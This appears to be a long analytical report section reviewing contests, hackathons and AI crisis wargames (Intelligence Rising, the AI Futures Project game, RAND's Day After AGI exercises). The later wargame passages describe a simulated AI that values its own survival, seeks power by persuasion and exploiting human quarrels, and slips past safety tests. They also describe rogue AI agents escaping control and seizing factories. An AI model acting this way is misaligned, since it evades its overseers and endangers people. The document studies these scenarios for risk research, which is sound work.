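| Task | Explain superintelligence and how it might threaten humanity | Spread the key ideas of Aguirre's essay | Convey a positive future in a meme | Show a hopeful future made possible by technology |
| Main criteria | Conveying the risks; accuracy and plausibility; reach | Engagement with the essay and the contest's goals; craft; accessibility | Positive and scientifically grounded | Problems solved, people thriving, emotional force |
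| Use of AI | Allowed; entrants had to disclose where and how | Allowed; entrants rated their use from 0 to 10 | No rule in the launch announcement | Allowed in production; Diamandis wanted human scripts |
| Sponsor | Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Institute | Foresight Institute | XPRIZE, with Google, Salesforce, ARK Invest and individual donors |
| Prize fund | $70,000 | Over $100,000 | $10,000 | $3.5 million or more |

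### Do sponsors buy the message?

It is natural to suspect that these contests are advertising, since an advocacy group that wants to stop AGI pays for frightening art and a company that sells AI pays for cheerful films. In the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, *Tech-Bros wünschen sich positives Geschichtenerzählen* made this case against the XPRIZE. It recalled earlier technology companies' grand promises, such as connecting humanity, and argued that they faded once billions in profit were at stake. It also quoted Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK Invest and backed the prize, as hoping the contest might reveal blueprints for technologies worth trillions of dollars.

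Sponsors' money clearly does set the direction of the message. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be harmless could hardly score well on conveying its risks, and a film in which humanity permanently loses control had no chance at the XPRIZE. Any contest with a theme limits entries in this way, and the organisers stated theirs openly. The more interesting question is how much they did to keep inaccurate or one-sided work from winning.

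Superintelligence Imagined did best on this. Only one of its nine judges worked for the Future of Life Institute. Liang worked for Google, and another judge, Beatrice Erkers, directed Existential Hope at the Foresight Institute. Commenting on one short story, Erkers was delighted that it was "not all doomy". An earlier copy of the brief, also on the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* page, had a reading list with three texts sceptical of the danger, including *Don't Fear the Terminator*, by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun. The institute therefore showed entrants opposing arguments, but it suggested that they might answer these in their work, so it still expected them to reach its own conclusion.

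Keep the Future Human had the least independent panel of the three contests whose judges are known in any detail, because the essay's author and his colleagues decided who had best conveyed it. The XPRIZE panel was the second most independent. XPRIZE (2026) named four judges: the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the novelist Neal Stephenson, Mira Lane and Rod Roddenberry. Lane is a vice president at Google, and Roddenberry, whose father created *Star Trek*, was one of the contest's backers. An invitation to the final from Moonshots, the company that staged it, also listed Wood as a judge, though the event included a second competition.

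According to Kelley and Inteligencia, Google was also involved before the final, choosing the fifty official films with XPRIZE and Range Media Partners, the talent company that will help produce the feature. XPRIZE later added a note to its announcement saying that people had raised concerns about the judging and some of the videos. It had removed some of these videos from its YouTube playlist, and it explained that a partner had managed the reviews so far but that XPRIZE would take an active part in the last stages.

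*The Gifted* also won the $50,000 audience prize, which the public decided by vote. This is some evidence that it did not win merely because it suited the sponsors. However, the public chose from fifty films that the organisers had already picked, so the vote shows only that people preferred it to other hopeful films. We don't know how it would have fared against a good cautionary film.

The sponsors also have different kinds of interests. Google sells tools for making such films and recommended one of them, Flow, in its call for entries, so it stood to gain from the entries as well as from their message. For another film award, 1BFS's *AI Film Award Submission Criteria* for 2026 required competitors for a $1 million prize to generate their video with Google's Gemini tools. The Future of Life Institute sells no AI product, but it wants particular laws and policies, and frightened voters would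 presumably help it get them. A sponsor with an interest can still be right, but the interest gives viewers a reason to look for independent evidence, which is difficult when they come across a film on its maker's own channel and don't know who paid for it.

The organisers of the warnings argue that they are informing people about a danger imposed on them. When the 2024 contest opened, Aguirre told FAD Magazine that the public needed to understand what superintelligent AI could mean, and called art a powerful tool for education. The institute also argued in the brief that accuracy makes the work more persuasive, because an unrealistic picture of the risks is unlikely to make anyone take them seriously. This belief is convenient for the institute, but *The Terminator* is hardly realistic, and Diamandis's whole case depends on films like it having frightened a great many people.

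Diamandis told Observer that Hollywood has shown little but dystopias for decades, and asked why anyone who pictures the future that way would want to live in it. He thinks fear of AI is growing and will lead to serious social unrest. He wants to "flood" YouTube with positive visions, so that young people have something like the *Star Trek* of his childhood, which he credits with inspiring his career.

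Diamandis's argument overlooks causes of fear other than films. Quiroz-Gutierrez set the prize against a background of layoffs, including 4,000 at the payments company Block, and warnings from business leaders that AI would replace office workers. People who fear for their jobs for these reasons did not get the fear from *Ex Machina*, and a film about a kind machine will not remove its cause. Diamandis also treats fear as the problem without first asking how much of it the facts justify. A film that calms people does harm if advanced AI is as dangerous as the Future of Life Institute believes, and the institute's own contests do harm if it is not, but neither side's films can settle how dangerous AI is.

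XPRIZE and Moonshots also defended optimism by arguing that inventions first appear as stories. XPRIZE pointed to the communicators and video calls of *Star Trek*, and Moonshots to the submarine and the trip to the moon. These examples are real, but they were chosen in hindsight from stories that came true. Science fiction also describes many devices that nobody has built, and without counting those, it is hard to tell whether stories lead to inventions or writers sometimes guess well.

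Some organisers encourage both fearful and hopeful work about AI. The Future of Life Institute paid for hopeful visions of the future in 2022, and one of the special prizes it suggested for Keep the Future Human was for the best positive vision, with an explanation of how people got there. A United Nations agency held the AI for Good Film Festival in Geneva in July 2025, and the films dealt with both the challenges and the possibilities of AI, according to Acosta (2025), though the festival's name suggests that its hosts lean towards hope.

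Of the four contests in the table, the two that asked for hopeful work offered about twenty times as much money as the two that asked for warnings, although most of the hopeful contests' money was the production budget for one film. A sponsor who wanted to answer the critics could split a prize equally between the best warning and the best hopeful work, and ask people with no stake in either to check both for accuracy.

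## What happens at a hackathon on AI futures, and what comes of it afterwards?

Hackathon teams have to propose something that people could start building the following week, unlike entrants in film or worldbuilding contests. On 5 and 6 February 2024, the Foresight Institute and the Future of Life Institute held a hackathon in San Francisco to design institutions for transformative AI, meaning AI with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. The organisers published a detailed report, so readers can follow all the proposals from the first vote to the prizes, and some of them further.

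### Two days in San Francisco

The call for participants, which elte posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited leading researchers, funders and builders in fields from AI to game theory. The Foresight Institute planned for up to 45 participants and sent them a reading list and a survey about the benefits of AI, the problems ahead and how well existing institutions govern the technology. In *Existential Hope Transformative AI Institution Design Hackathon*, Erkers (2024) counted 61 people, including mentors and judges. Many already worked on AI governance or safety, so they knew the subject better than a typical entrant to a public contest.

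Participants first listed the 36 goals for transformative AI that they thought most important. They sorted these into six categories, voted on the categories, and noted which existing institutions worked towards each goal and where those institutions fell short. One group wrote that the American standards agency NIST lacked the money, expertise and infrastructure to evaluate AI thoroughly, and that the European Union's AI Office had trouble attracting skilled staff.

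The participants then chose the nine goals that looked most tractable and formed a team around each. Every team sketched an institution, which other people red-teamed for weak points. Each team also had to make a prototype, such as a policy draft, an app or a survey, and a plan for turning it into a working institution, with milestones and a rough budget.

Six judges scored the results from 1 to 100 on each of three criteria: relevance and impact, practical feasibility, and prototype quality. Two of the judges worked for the Future of Life Institute, one had co-founded the Foresight Institute, and one was on the technical staff of the AI company Anthropic. The winning team received $10,000, and two runners-up received $5,000 each.

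### The vote and the prizes

Each participant had three votes. The table sets the votes beside the prizes, with the nine proposals sorted roughly by subject.

| Category | Votes | Share | Closest proposals | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global governance and cooperation | 40 | 28% | Global Deliberation Coordinator; World Convention on Transformative AI | $5,000, to the first |
| Ethical and safe development of AI | 31 | 22% | Evals for Evals Institute | None |
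| Human potential and agency | 26 | 18% | Flourishing Foundation; Open Source BCI Project | $10,000, to the first |
| Sustainable development and equality | 17 | 12% | SECHI Institute | None |
| Epistemics (how people come to know things) | 14 | 10% | Common Knowledge Generator | None |
| Future visioning and scenario planning | 14 | 10% | Scenario Planning Institution; Delphi Collaboration Protocol | $5,000, to the first |

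Safe development came second in the vote, but the proposal closest to it, the Evals for Evals Institute, won nothing. The institute would have certified the organisations that run evaluations (tests of what an AI model can do and how it behaves) before a model's release, so that a developer could not pass off a weak test as proof of safety. The top prize went to a team that wanted to certify consumer products for how well they support people's well-being.

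These results support only limited conclusions. The 22% is a share of votes, not of people. At three votes each, the 142 votes must have come from at least 48 people. If nobody voted twice for the same category, up to 31 of them, nearly two thirds, put safe development among their top three. The governance category also contained goals that most people would count as safety, such as global auditing of AI and a treaty with enforcement. With nine proposals and three prizes, any given proposal would have had a two-in-three chance of winning nothing if the prizes had been assigned at random.

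Judges scored a proposal's impact largely by how much it could contribute to the goal its own team had chosen. Teams did not clearly lose marks for choosing a less important goal, so the vote on what mattered most had little influence on the prizes.

The other two criteria favored proposals that a small group could start on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan to certify AI evaluators scores 90 for impact, 40 for feasibility because the European Commission would have to adopt it, and 50 for a prototype that is only a draft protocol. A plan to rate consumer apps scores 60, 80 and 70, and wins by 210 points to 180. Erkers does not give the real scores or say how the judges weighted the criteria, but any weighting close to equal would have this effect. Scoring this way is sensible for choosing a project that will still be running a month later, but poor for finding the institution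 that would most reduce the danger from advanced AI, because that institution would probably need the consent of governments or large companies, which no team can get in two days.

### What became of the nine proposals

Three months later, Duettmann and Erkers (2024) wrote in *Designing Governance for Transformative AI* that all three prize-winning proposals were "currently being incubated into real-world institutions". Both held senior posts at the Foresight Institute, so this is the organisers' own account. They did not say who was incubating the proposals or how the work was funded.

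The winning team has the clearest record. Before the prize, one of its four members, Mingzhu He, had co-founded a group that Foresight Institute's *February Newsletter* (2024) called the Flourishing Foundation, "currently known as Conscious Tech Collective". Mingzhu He is now executive director of the Flourishing Systems Foundation, which looks like the same group under a third name. The foundation designs indicators of human and planetary flourishing, according to *Metrics with a Soul*, its invitation to a breakfast session in San Francisco. It also runs its own futures exercises, such as *Vision Games 2126*, in which participants imagine life a hundred years from now.

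The organisation exists and still works on measuring well-being. But Duettmann and Erkers did not mention the certification, the most concrete part of the winning proposal, in their May 2024 description, and there is no sign that the foundation has launched it. A separate group is building HumaneBench, a test of how well language models support well-being, according to the newsletter post *Seeds of change*. Nothing connects that test to the hackathon, and that group may well have arrived at the idea independently.

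The Global Deliberation Coordinator shared second place. Its team wanted to sell a service that would bring together a representative sample of the world's population to deliberate on questions such as how to develop AI. Companies or bodies such as the United Nations would promise in advance to pay for deliberations, and the team would use those promises to raise money to build the service. Searches for the coordinator's name find no trace of it after May 2024.

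One member of that team, Aviv Ovadya, does work on the subject. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Aviv Ovadya* page describes him as founder and chief executive of the AI & Democracy Foundation. It predates the hackathon, since *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) gave it as his affiliation two months before the event. The foundation's team list includes none of his six hackathon teammates.

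Other people have also pursued global citizen deliberation on AI. In September 2024, Davies invited people in Washington to discuss five practical proposals, building on a new paper about the idea (Davies, 2024, *OpenGovHub discussion*). In 2026, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay in Noema, was still proposing a global deliberation. The idea has plenty of supporters, so little of the credit for it belongs to the hackathon.

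The other runner-up, the Scenario Planning Institution, set out to show the public possible futures that corporations, large nations and armed forces overlook. Within three months, by May 2024, it had become the Transformative Simulations Research Institute, which planned to use wargames, computer games and role-plays to study how people might respond to transformative AI. Searches under the new name find no later trace of it either.

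The organisers' follow-up left out the six proposals without prizes, and it is unclear whether any of them got further than the report. This is a pity, because some were at least as interesting as the winners:

- **Evals for Evals Institute.** Its team planned to draft the requirements that evaluators would have to meet, consult industry and academics, publish a white paper and then press the European Commission to adopt the scheme.
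- **World Convention on Transformative AI.** States would commit in advance to attend a conference once AI passed agreed technical milestones. This is a clever way round the problem that governments won't agree today on how urgent the matter is, though somebody would still have to decide when AI had passed a milestone.
- **Common Knowledge Generator.** A platform would present verified information in several languages and from several points of view, starting with scientists as users.
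- **Delphi Collaboration Protocol.** Many contributors would build shared models of world problems for decision-makers. The team wanted to try the method first on questions whose answers were already known, which would have been a proper test.
- **Open Source BCI Project.** BCI stands for brain-computer interface. The team wanted to write a free operating system for such devices that protects users' privacy.
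- **SECHI Institute.** SECHI stands for "Simulation-Enabled Cooperative Human Intelligence". Its only team member, Steve Coy, proposed software that would simulate the Earth and human activity, and help people manage both. The software's name was TimeLike, and the Foresight Institute's event page lists TimeLike Systems among the participants' affiliations, so this project too seems to have existed beforehand.

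One organisation is known to be active, but it existed before the hackathon. Two proposals have had no known activity since the organisers announced their incubation. A prize may still have helped the organisation, and the event may have started friendships or collaborations that nobody recorded.

### Imagining uses for a fictional government

Some hackathons about AI's future focus on its benefits rather than on preventing harm. In March 2026, Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, held an online "policy hackathon" for 22 young people from its Common Futures Conversations community. They had to propose ways the government of Valdoria, an invented country, could benefit from adopting AI (Chatham House, *Young people generate ideas for AI adoption in ‘policy hackathon’*, 2026). The event ran from 10 to 19 March, far longer than most hackathons.

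The winning team of four designed Guardian Angel, a tool that analyses which files and systems ministry employees access for signs of a security risk. Other teams proposed a platform to link health and social care, an early warning system for tariffs and other trade shocks, and a model for allocating resources within a healthcare system.

An invented country makes the task easier to set, since participants don't need to know any real country's procurement law. But it also leaves out the people most likely to object, a real ministry's staff. They might ask who sees their access records, how often the system accuses an innocent person, and whether managers could use it to find out who has been talking to journalists. Rowan Wilkinson, a researcher at Chatham House, said participants had to wrestle with how to make such systems transparent and democratic while keeping them secure and affordable.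 Chatham House calls the proposals transferable, which can only be tested in a real government.

The brief was to work out how governments should adopt AI, on the assumption that they should. That is a reasonable topic for a hackathon, but the results are only indirectly relevant to safety research. The main benefit was probably that participants got practice thinking about public policy.

### Research sprints

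The non-profit Apart Research uses weekend hackathons, which it also calls sprints, to bring newcomers into AI safety. Teams submit research reports instead of plans for institutions. Some reports describe experiments on AI models, and others are about governance. A governance hackathon in Berkeley started from the observation that people can track the hardware used to train advanced AI, and that training runs leave recognisable patterns in computing use. A team could try to turn this into a method for checking whether a company is keeping to an agreement.

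Other researchers can check reports of this kind by repeating the tests, which they cannot do with an institutional design such as a world convention. If a team claims that a language model flatters its users under certain conditions, another researcher can run the same test the following week.

The weekend is only the first stage. Apart Research picks promising teams for its Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning an idea into a research proposal, and then for a Fellowship of four to six months, in which they try to produce a paper. As of November 2025, Apart Research gave these totals:

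| Stage or outcome | Total |
|---|---|
| Hackathons | 45 |
| Participants in hackathons | More than 5,000 |
| Research reports submitted | 485 (probably an older count) |
| People supported in the Studio since December 2024 | 45 |
| Fellows | 105 |
| Peer-reviewed publications by fellows | 22 |
| Job placements | 30, at more than 20 organisations |

The programme has grown quickly. For 2023, Apart Research reported 17 sprints with more than 1,000 participants and over 170 projects. By then, ten of its 24 fellows had finished their research, which had led to three workshop papers. A later count lists more than 6,000 participants and 55 events, but the number of papers is still 22, perhaps because nobody updated it.

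Thirty placements among more than 5,000 participants is about 0.6%. This low rate fits Apart Research's deliberate approach of letting many people in and taking few of them further. Apart also admits that it has tracked participants at local sites poorly, so more people may have gone into safety work than it counted.

It is harder to tell how many of the thirty would have found such work anyway. People who give up a weekend to study AI safety are already interested in it, and those who do well would presumably impress employers elsewhere. Some individual cases are fairly convincing. Apart Research says that Sami Jawhar joined METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, largely because of a hackathon project. Luke Marks, later a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated that the Fellowship had saved him one and a half to two years. But Apart Research chose these testimonials for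 a fundraising appeal. It would learn more by comparing the people it only just admitted to the Studio with those it only just turned away, and counting how many in each group worked in AI safety two years later.

The papers are easier to credit to the programme because its staff supervised the work. One paper introduced DarkBench, a set of tests for manipulative behaviour in language models. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, selected it for an oral presentation in 2025, which it offered to about 1.8% of submissions. Apart Research says this work led the EU AI Office to invite Esben Kran, then Apart's chief executive, to advise on testing for manipulation. That would be a case of uptake, but the claim comes from the organisation that benefits from it, and claims of influence on research need stricter evidence.

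### Why the results get lost

Most hackathon projects have no owner once the event is over. The Global Deliberation Coordinator team had seven members from seven organisations. After the hackathon they all had jobs or degrees to return to, and none of their employers had asked for a global deliberation service. The project that lasted came from the winning team, which included someone who already ran an organisation on the same subject. This is only one case, but it fits the expectation that a project is more likely to continue if a team member already works on its subject.

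The prizes could not change this, because they were too small for anyone to leave a job. Divided equally, the $10,000 prize came to $2,500 for each winner, and the two $5,000 prizes came to about $714 for each member of the deliberation team and about $833 for each member of the scenario team. Apart Research estimates that staff support for one fellow costs about $5,000, and its partners provide at least as much again in free computing. At that rate, the Foresight Institute's whole prize fund would have paid for staff support for four people for a few months.

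Participants also have very little time to find out whether an idea is any good. One of the brain-computer interface team's goals was to raise everyone's baseline happiness a thousandfold. It is hard to say what that would mean, but the goal was still in the final report after red-teaming. The SECHI Institute's measures of success included dealing with all the major global crises. Critics at a hackathon have their own prototypes to finish, but one with a free afternoon could have persuaded both teams to choose more modest goals.

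Organisers have found several ways to keep more of the results. The most effective is probably to pay for later stages, as Apart Research does, and to treat the weekend mainly as a way to choose people. Apart also helped one team win £60,000 in research grants from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. That is several times what the Foresight Institute gave in prizes, and enough to employ somebody.

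Prizes can also be things a team needs to continue its work. At a hackathon on AI and biosecurity in April 2026, the best projects could win an invitation to the Fellowship. The Foresight Institute hosted the Berlin site. According to Apart Research's *AIxBio Hackathon 2026* (2026), the winning team there would get three months of round-the-clock access to the institute's workspace and laboratory, which is more useful than money, at least for a team that lives in Berlin.

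Findings from the same event could also be lost because a hundred short reports are of little use to anyone without time to read them. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026), in *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, expected more than 100 teams and planned to combine findings from all four tracks for a security workshop. Such a summary would preserve a pattern that several teams noticed independently, even if they all stopped work after the hackathon.

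A longer event also helps. EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, ran a summer programme in which newcomers worked on research projects with mentors. Some continued after it ended, often for several months, and their work led to at least four workshop papers, the first publication for most of the participants involved. But people with jobs can spare a weekend far more easily than a summer, so Apart Research keeps its first stage short.

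Finally, before the event begins, an organiser can find somebody who wants the results. Apart Research has used its events to produce hundreds of test tasks for METR, and the Cooperative AI Foundation used results from a joint hackathon in a report on the risks of many AI systems interacting. Designers of institutions need such a recipient even more than researchers do, because a treaty body or a certification scheme is useless until some authority adopts it. The Foresight Institute's six judges included nobody from a government or a standards agency. Chatham House did include an official, a product manager from the British government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, but it had asked for ideas for a fictional country.

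## What do people learn by acting out an AI race or crisis?

In a tabletop exercise, players with their own goals take the roles of people who might object to a plan. A team can't just write that China signs a treaty, because the person playing China's president may refuse. At Chatham House's hackathon, by contrast, nobody represented the ministry staff whose computer use the winning tool would monitor.

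The best-documented exercise about AI is Intelligence Rising, which grew out of the role-plays that Avin and colleagues described in 2020. Its makers want to explore possible futures and make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI.

### One turn of the game

Avin and colleagues designed an early version of the exercise for eight players. Four play the presidents of China and the United States, China's defence minister and the American secretary of defence. The other four play the chief executives and heads of AI research at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Each player reads one sheet about their organisation and another about their character.

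A turn starts with negotiations, in which players can promise each other anything. They then choose public actions and private ones, which they can hide from their rivals. Each organisation also divides a limited supply of AI research talent among its projects. Players roll dice to determine whether a project succeeds, with one die for each unit of talent assigned to it.

Suppose Alphabet's chief executive promises the American president to hold back her next system until her staff are sure it is safe. She suspects that Tencent is racing ahead, so she secretly assigns most of her researchers to the system. The president can try to find out by spying on the company, but that takes time he could spend on other things, such as talking to China. The chief executive lied without being told to, because she could not see what Tencent was doing.

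The facilitator decides what these actions achieve, privately tells the teams anything secret, and opens the next turn with an update on the world. After the last turn, the facilitator reveals everything hidden, so the president learns about the broken promise. Players assess how well they met their characters' goals and say where they disagreed with a ruling. This discussion is the main check on the facilitator, who may have been wrong about what a president can do or how an AI would behave.

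In one free-form game in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The scenario ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, though a universal basic income kept most people content. Somebody had developed AGI, and sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. This outcome is hardly more informative than science fiction without the discussion that led to it.

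### From free play to fixed rules

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) traces the game to July 2017, when three researchers in Oxford and Cambridge explored a first version, though it also gives 2018 as the year of initial development. Until mid-2019 the game had almost no rules. Players chose their own roles and did whatever they had time for. The facilitators wanted players to be realistic but not too cautious, so about one action in ten was supposed to be something the player thought only 10% likely. A game with 50 actions would then have about five surprises, so any particular course of events will be very improbable, even if everyone plays well.

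Free play covered many possibilities but made it hard to see patterns across games. At a five-day workshop in 2019, the designers settled on four teams, two for governments and two for companies, and a technology tree, a chart showing which inventions players need before they can attempt others. Each team could take up to two policy actions per turn and had to commit to them before learning the other teams' choices. The facilitator judged the results partly by each team's budget and its scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power.

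The pandemic then forced the designers to move the game online. They simplified the tree and set formal conditions for each team to win and for everybody to lose. They also added "concerns", which are harms from AI products that players can try to reduce. Transformative AI, which the designers call "radically transformative", is at the top of the tree. It can be either AGI, which in this game means a goal-driven agent, or a comprehensive set of AI services.

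Fixed rules make games easier to compare, but they also build in more of the designers' beliefs, which can go out of date. The early structured game limited the supply of researchers because the designers had seen top talent gathering at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2019. They now think computing power has become the dominant factor. A player who learned to compete for researchers would have been badly prepared for a shortage of chips.

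The facilitator still has to improvise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed in how they decided whether a government could nationalise a company and how safe an advanced AI turned out to be. The decision about safety can determine whether humanity survives the game, so players should be careful about drawing conclusions from the ending.

### What the facilitators noticed in 43 games

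Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games that took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each. They had three research questions:

1. What do decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years?
2. Which storylines, strategies and kinds of behaviour recurred?
3. How had running the game changed the facilitators' own views?

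The evidence is what three facilitators remembered and wrote down. After each game they were supposed to fill in a form on the main events and on eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, but they did so for 17 of the 43 games. They wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. At least 15 or so games therefore had neither a form nor a report, and for those the study relies on memories up to four years old.

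The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not facilitated any of the games. He gave each facilitator their own old forms to reread. Each then listed answers to the three questions alone, and the group sorted the answers together. Listing answers separately was a sensible precaution, but the facilitators had already been sharing lessons for years. They had also helped design the game, and they say they may have pushed its stories in particular directions.

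The most discussed pattern was a race between companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes the game's developers as finding that a race usually develops, with companies "emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally". In the game, governments that think they are losing sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the developers reported growing concern about this over the years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also saw players repeatedly make international agreements and then face doubts about how robust they were. Cyberattacks and unexpected crises often changed the course of a game.

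In most games, companies made progress faster than governments could plan for it, and most policies were reactions to harm that had already happened. This may well be true of the real world, but the game can't show it, because its designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead and cause concerns unless governments acted early. A government with two policy actions per turn will also fall behind if, say, companies cause three new concerns in the same time. The rules did allow players to act early, and they usually didn't, which is weaker evidence but still of some interest.

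Some of the facilitators' other messages for policymakers barely depend on the games. For example, they argue that a few companies and states hold most of the power over AI, and support this mainly with facts about the market for chips and researchers. The argument is reasonable, but the 43 games add little evidence for it.

Who played also matters. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five took place at conferences of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI. The other groups included four at AI companies and two at insurers, and most of these groups heard about the game by word of mouth. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think expert players make the game more realistic. That seems right for the technology, but a real president probably knows less about AI than these players did and more about getting a bill through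 Congress.

People who worry about AI still race when they play chief executives. This might mean that less worried people would race even harder. Or the players may have raced because they believe chief executives do, in which case the game only reproduced an opinion they already held. Watching groups of real executives play would help to distinguish the two explanations.

It is less clear what the players themselves learned. Avin and colleagues reported that most players wanted to play again, and that people got more out of the game if they already knew something about AI and their role. Players also seemed more engaged and creative in person than online, where e-mail distracted them. None of these findings measures learning. Gruetzemacher and colleagues said a separate evaluation of participants was forthcoming, but it is unclear whether it has appeared. A good test would give an unfamiliar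 crisis to players and to a similar group who had spent the same hours reading about AI policy. Judges would then compare the two groups' plans without knowing who had played.

The game has since spread to new audiences. *Intelligence Rising*, a page from CSER, the Cambridge centre where Avin works, lists five versions, including an educational board game. Other people have built exercises for their own fields. According to *AGI animals wargame*, 19 leaders of the animal movement played one in Warsaw in September 2025. In the game, wars and food shortages kept pushing animal welfare aside, and mass campaigns struggled against political crackdowns. A campaigner could learn from this that a peacetime plan needs a second version for wartime, but the exercise doesn't show how likely such a war is.

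### A cautious America and a cautious China

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027, runs a game in which one player acts as the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a group of about a dozen. Other players took the roles of the US president and his chief of staff, and one man represented the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and AI improved at the pace forecast in AI 2027.

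Adler began by rolling dice for the AI's values. His AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival before the good of humanity if it had to choose. In the project's games, the AI's goals can be aligned, misaligned or a mixture of the two.

Letting chance decide whether the AI is aligned is a clever answer to the objection that worldbuilding contests are too easy, since players can't simply choose a friendly AI. However, the organisers still set the odds. If they make five results out of six misaligned, players will see many disasters, but the number of disasters won't be evidence of how hard alignment is.

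One player has described two games with different premises. In the first, the American government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the player expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent power. It wanted to avoid both human extinction and American dominance through AI, but the AIs won easily.

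The player explains this in terms of bargaining. If the United States proposes a pause and China refuses, the Americans can carry on and will probably win the race, at some risk that AI takes over. That would be bad for China, so it will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the first game China made a counterproposal, but even trading partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to support it. When China proposes the pause, it has little to offer an American government and a leading company that don't fear a takeover. In the second game China also had very little time, because play began about nine months before superintelligence.

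The argument is convincing, but one can make it without playing a game, and the two results add little to it. Each comes from a single game. In the second, the AI had drawn goals that made it very power-seeking, within some ethical limits. The player did not say what goals the AI had in the first, and friendlier goals could explain part of the easy victory. One of the people who helped run the second game thought China could have played more boldly, and wanted to try again with China pressing for a deal from the start.

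The organisers of the first game also assumed a worried and competent American government, and getting one may be the hardest part of achieving a pause. I expect nearly any plan would look good from that starting point.

Some lessons hold however the game ends. In the second game, somebody destroyed data centres with conventional missiles, which made Taiwan more important because it makes most new AI chips. If the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds three a month, a month's output is 3% of the total, but if missiles destroy half of the stock, it is 6% of what remains. Anyone can check this reasoning without trusting the facilitator, though few people would have thought of it without the game.

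The player also noticed that the American companies' safety tests missed the AI's misalignment because they mostly looked for outrageous behaviour, which this AI avoided. It gained power by advising people and exploiting their quarrels. Researchers could check whether real tests have the same gap. The game doesn't show that an AI could take over by persuasion, and the player doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games.

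A reader objected that the real world would contain thousands or millions of AIs with different goals, because the same model behaves differently under different instructions. Someone involved in the game replied that the five largest groups of AIs had controlled about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people, so a few factions were a fair approximation. Whether the approximation is fair depends on how concentrated the industry is, another premise organisers could vary.

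Adler pointed out that he is not a superintelligence, and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's would be. Changing the premise can't fix this, so games of this kind may make a misaligned AI look easier to beat than it would be, unless the facilitator compensates by letting mediocre plans succeed.

Short games may teach players about as much as long ones. One player of the AI Futures Project's game, which took more than six hours, later tried a similar 90-minute game and thought they had "maybe" learned about as much. In both games, the player was frustrated that clever strategies depended on quick rulings by a busy facilitator. This is one person's tentative impression, but if it is right, an organiser could run four short games in the time of one long one and change the premise each time.

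### RAND's simulated committee

RAND kept its Day After AGI exercises short so it could repeat them with many groups. Each takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen people play members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of one scenario, Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the committee still has to advise the president. In the second turn, a week later, the government learns that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents, whose motives are unknown, are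 spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

The players' advice depended above all on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both, so players wanted faster ways to trace an attack. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

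The scenario left out the attacker's identity, so it's no surprise that players asked for it. The more useful finding is that the responses exclude each other, so a wrong guess in the first week could make the right response impossible in the second. In all four sessions, players wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI to be set up before any crisis.

Players also discovered how little they knew about shutting down dangerous machines. They doubted that the government could do it on a large scale, and did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous or leave them alone because the country might need them.

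Smith and colleagues usually report how many groups raised a point, which helps readers, but a point can be important even if only one group raises it. Only one of the four groups noticed that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that every group's plan relied on. The other three recommended large-scale coordination with companies and allies without asking how they would reach them. This is a good argument for repeating an exercise with new people.

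Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four groups, including 11 in the last session. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The third group had one current or former official and eleven analysts, so its discussion is poor evidence of how a real committee would behave. Note-takers also recorded needs that a discussion only implied, which made it easier for RAND's analysts to find what they expected.

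The result is mostly a list of things players wished they had, which isn't evidence that those things would work. RAND plans to test some of them by giving future players better-protected infrastructure or a way to trace the attack quickly, and seeing whether it helps. If the analysts keep the rest of the scenario the same and run enough sessions, these tests could show which investments change players' decisions, but not whether anyone can build the tracing tool.

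The three exercises differ most in how they settle the question of whether the AI is safe.

| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project | RAND's Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Usually 8 to 12 | About a dozen in Adler's game | 10 to 16 |
| Length | About four and a half hours on average | More than six hours in one player's experience | Two hours |
| Opposing sides | Governments and companies | Governments, companies and the AI | None; all advise the same president |
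| What decides whether the AI is safe | The facilitator's judgement | A random draw of the AI's goals | The script |

### Can role-play predict what people will do?

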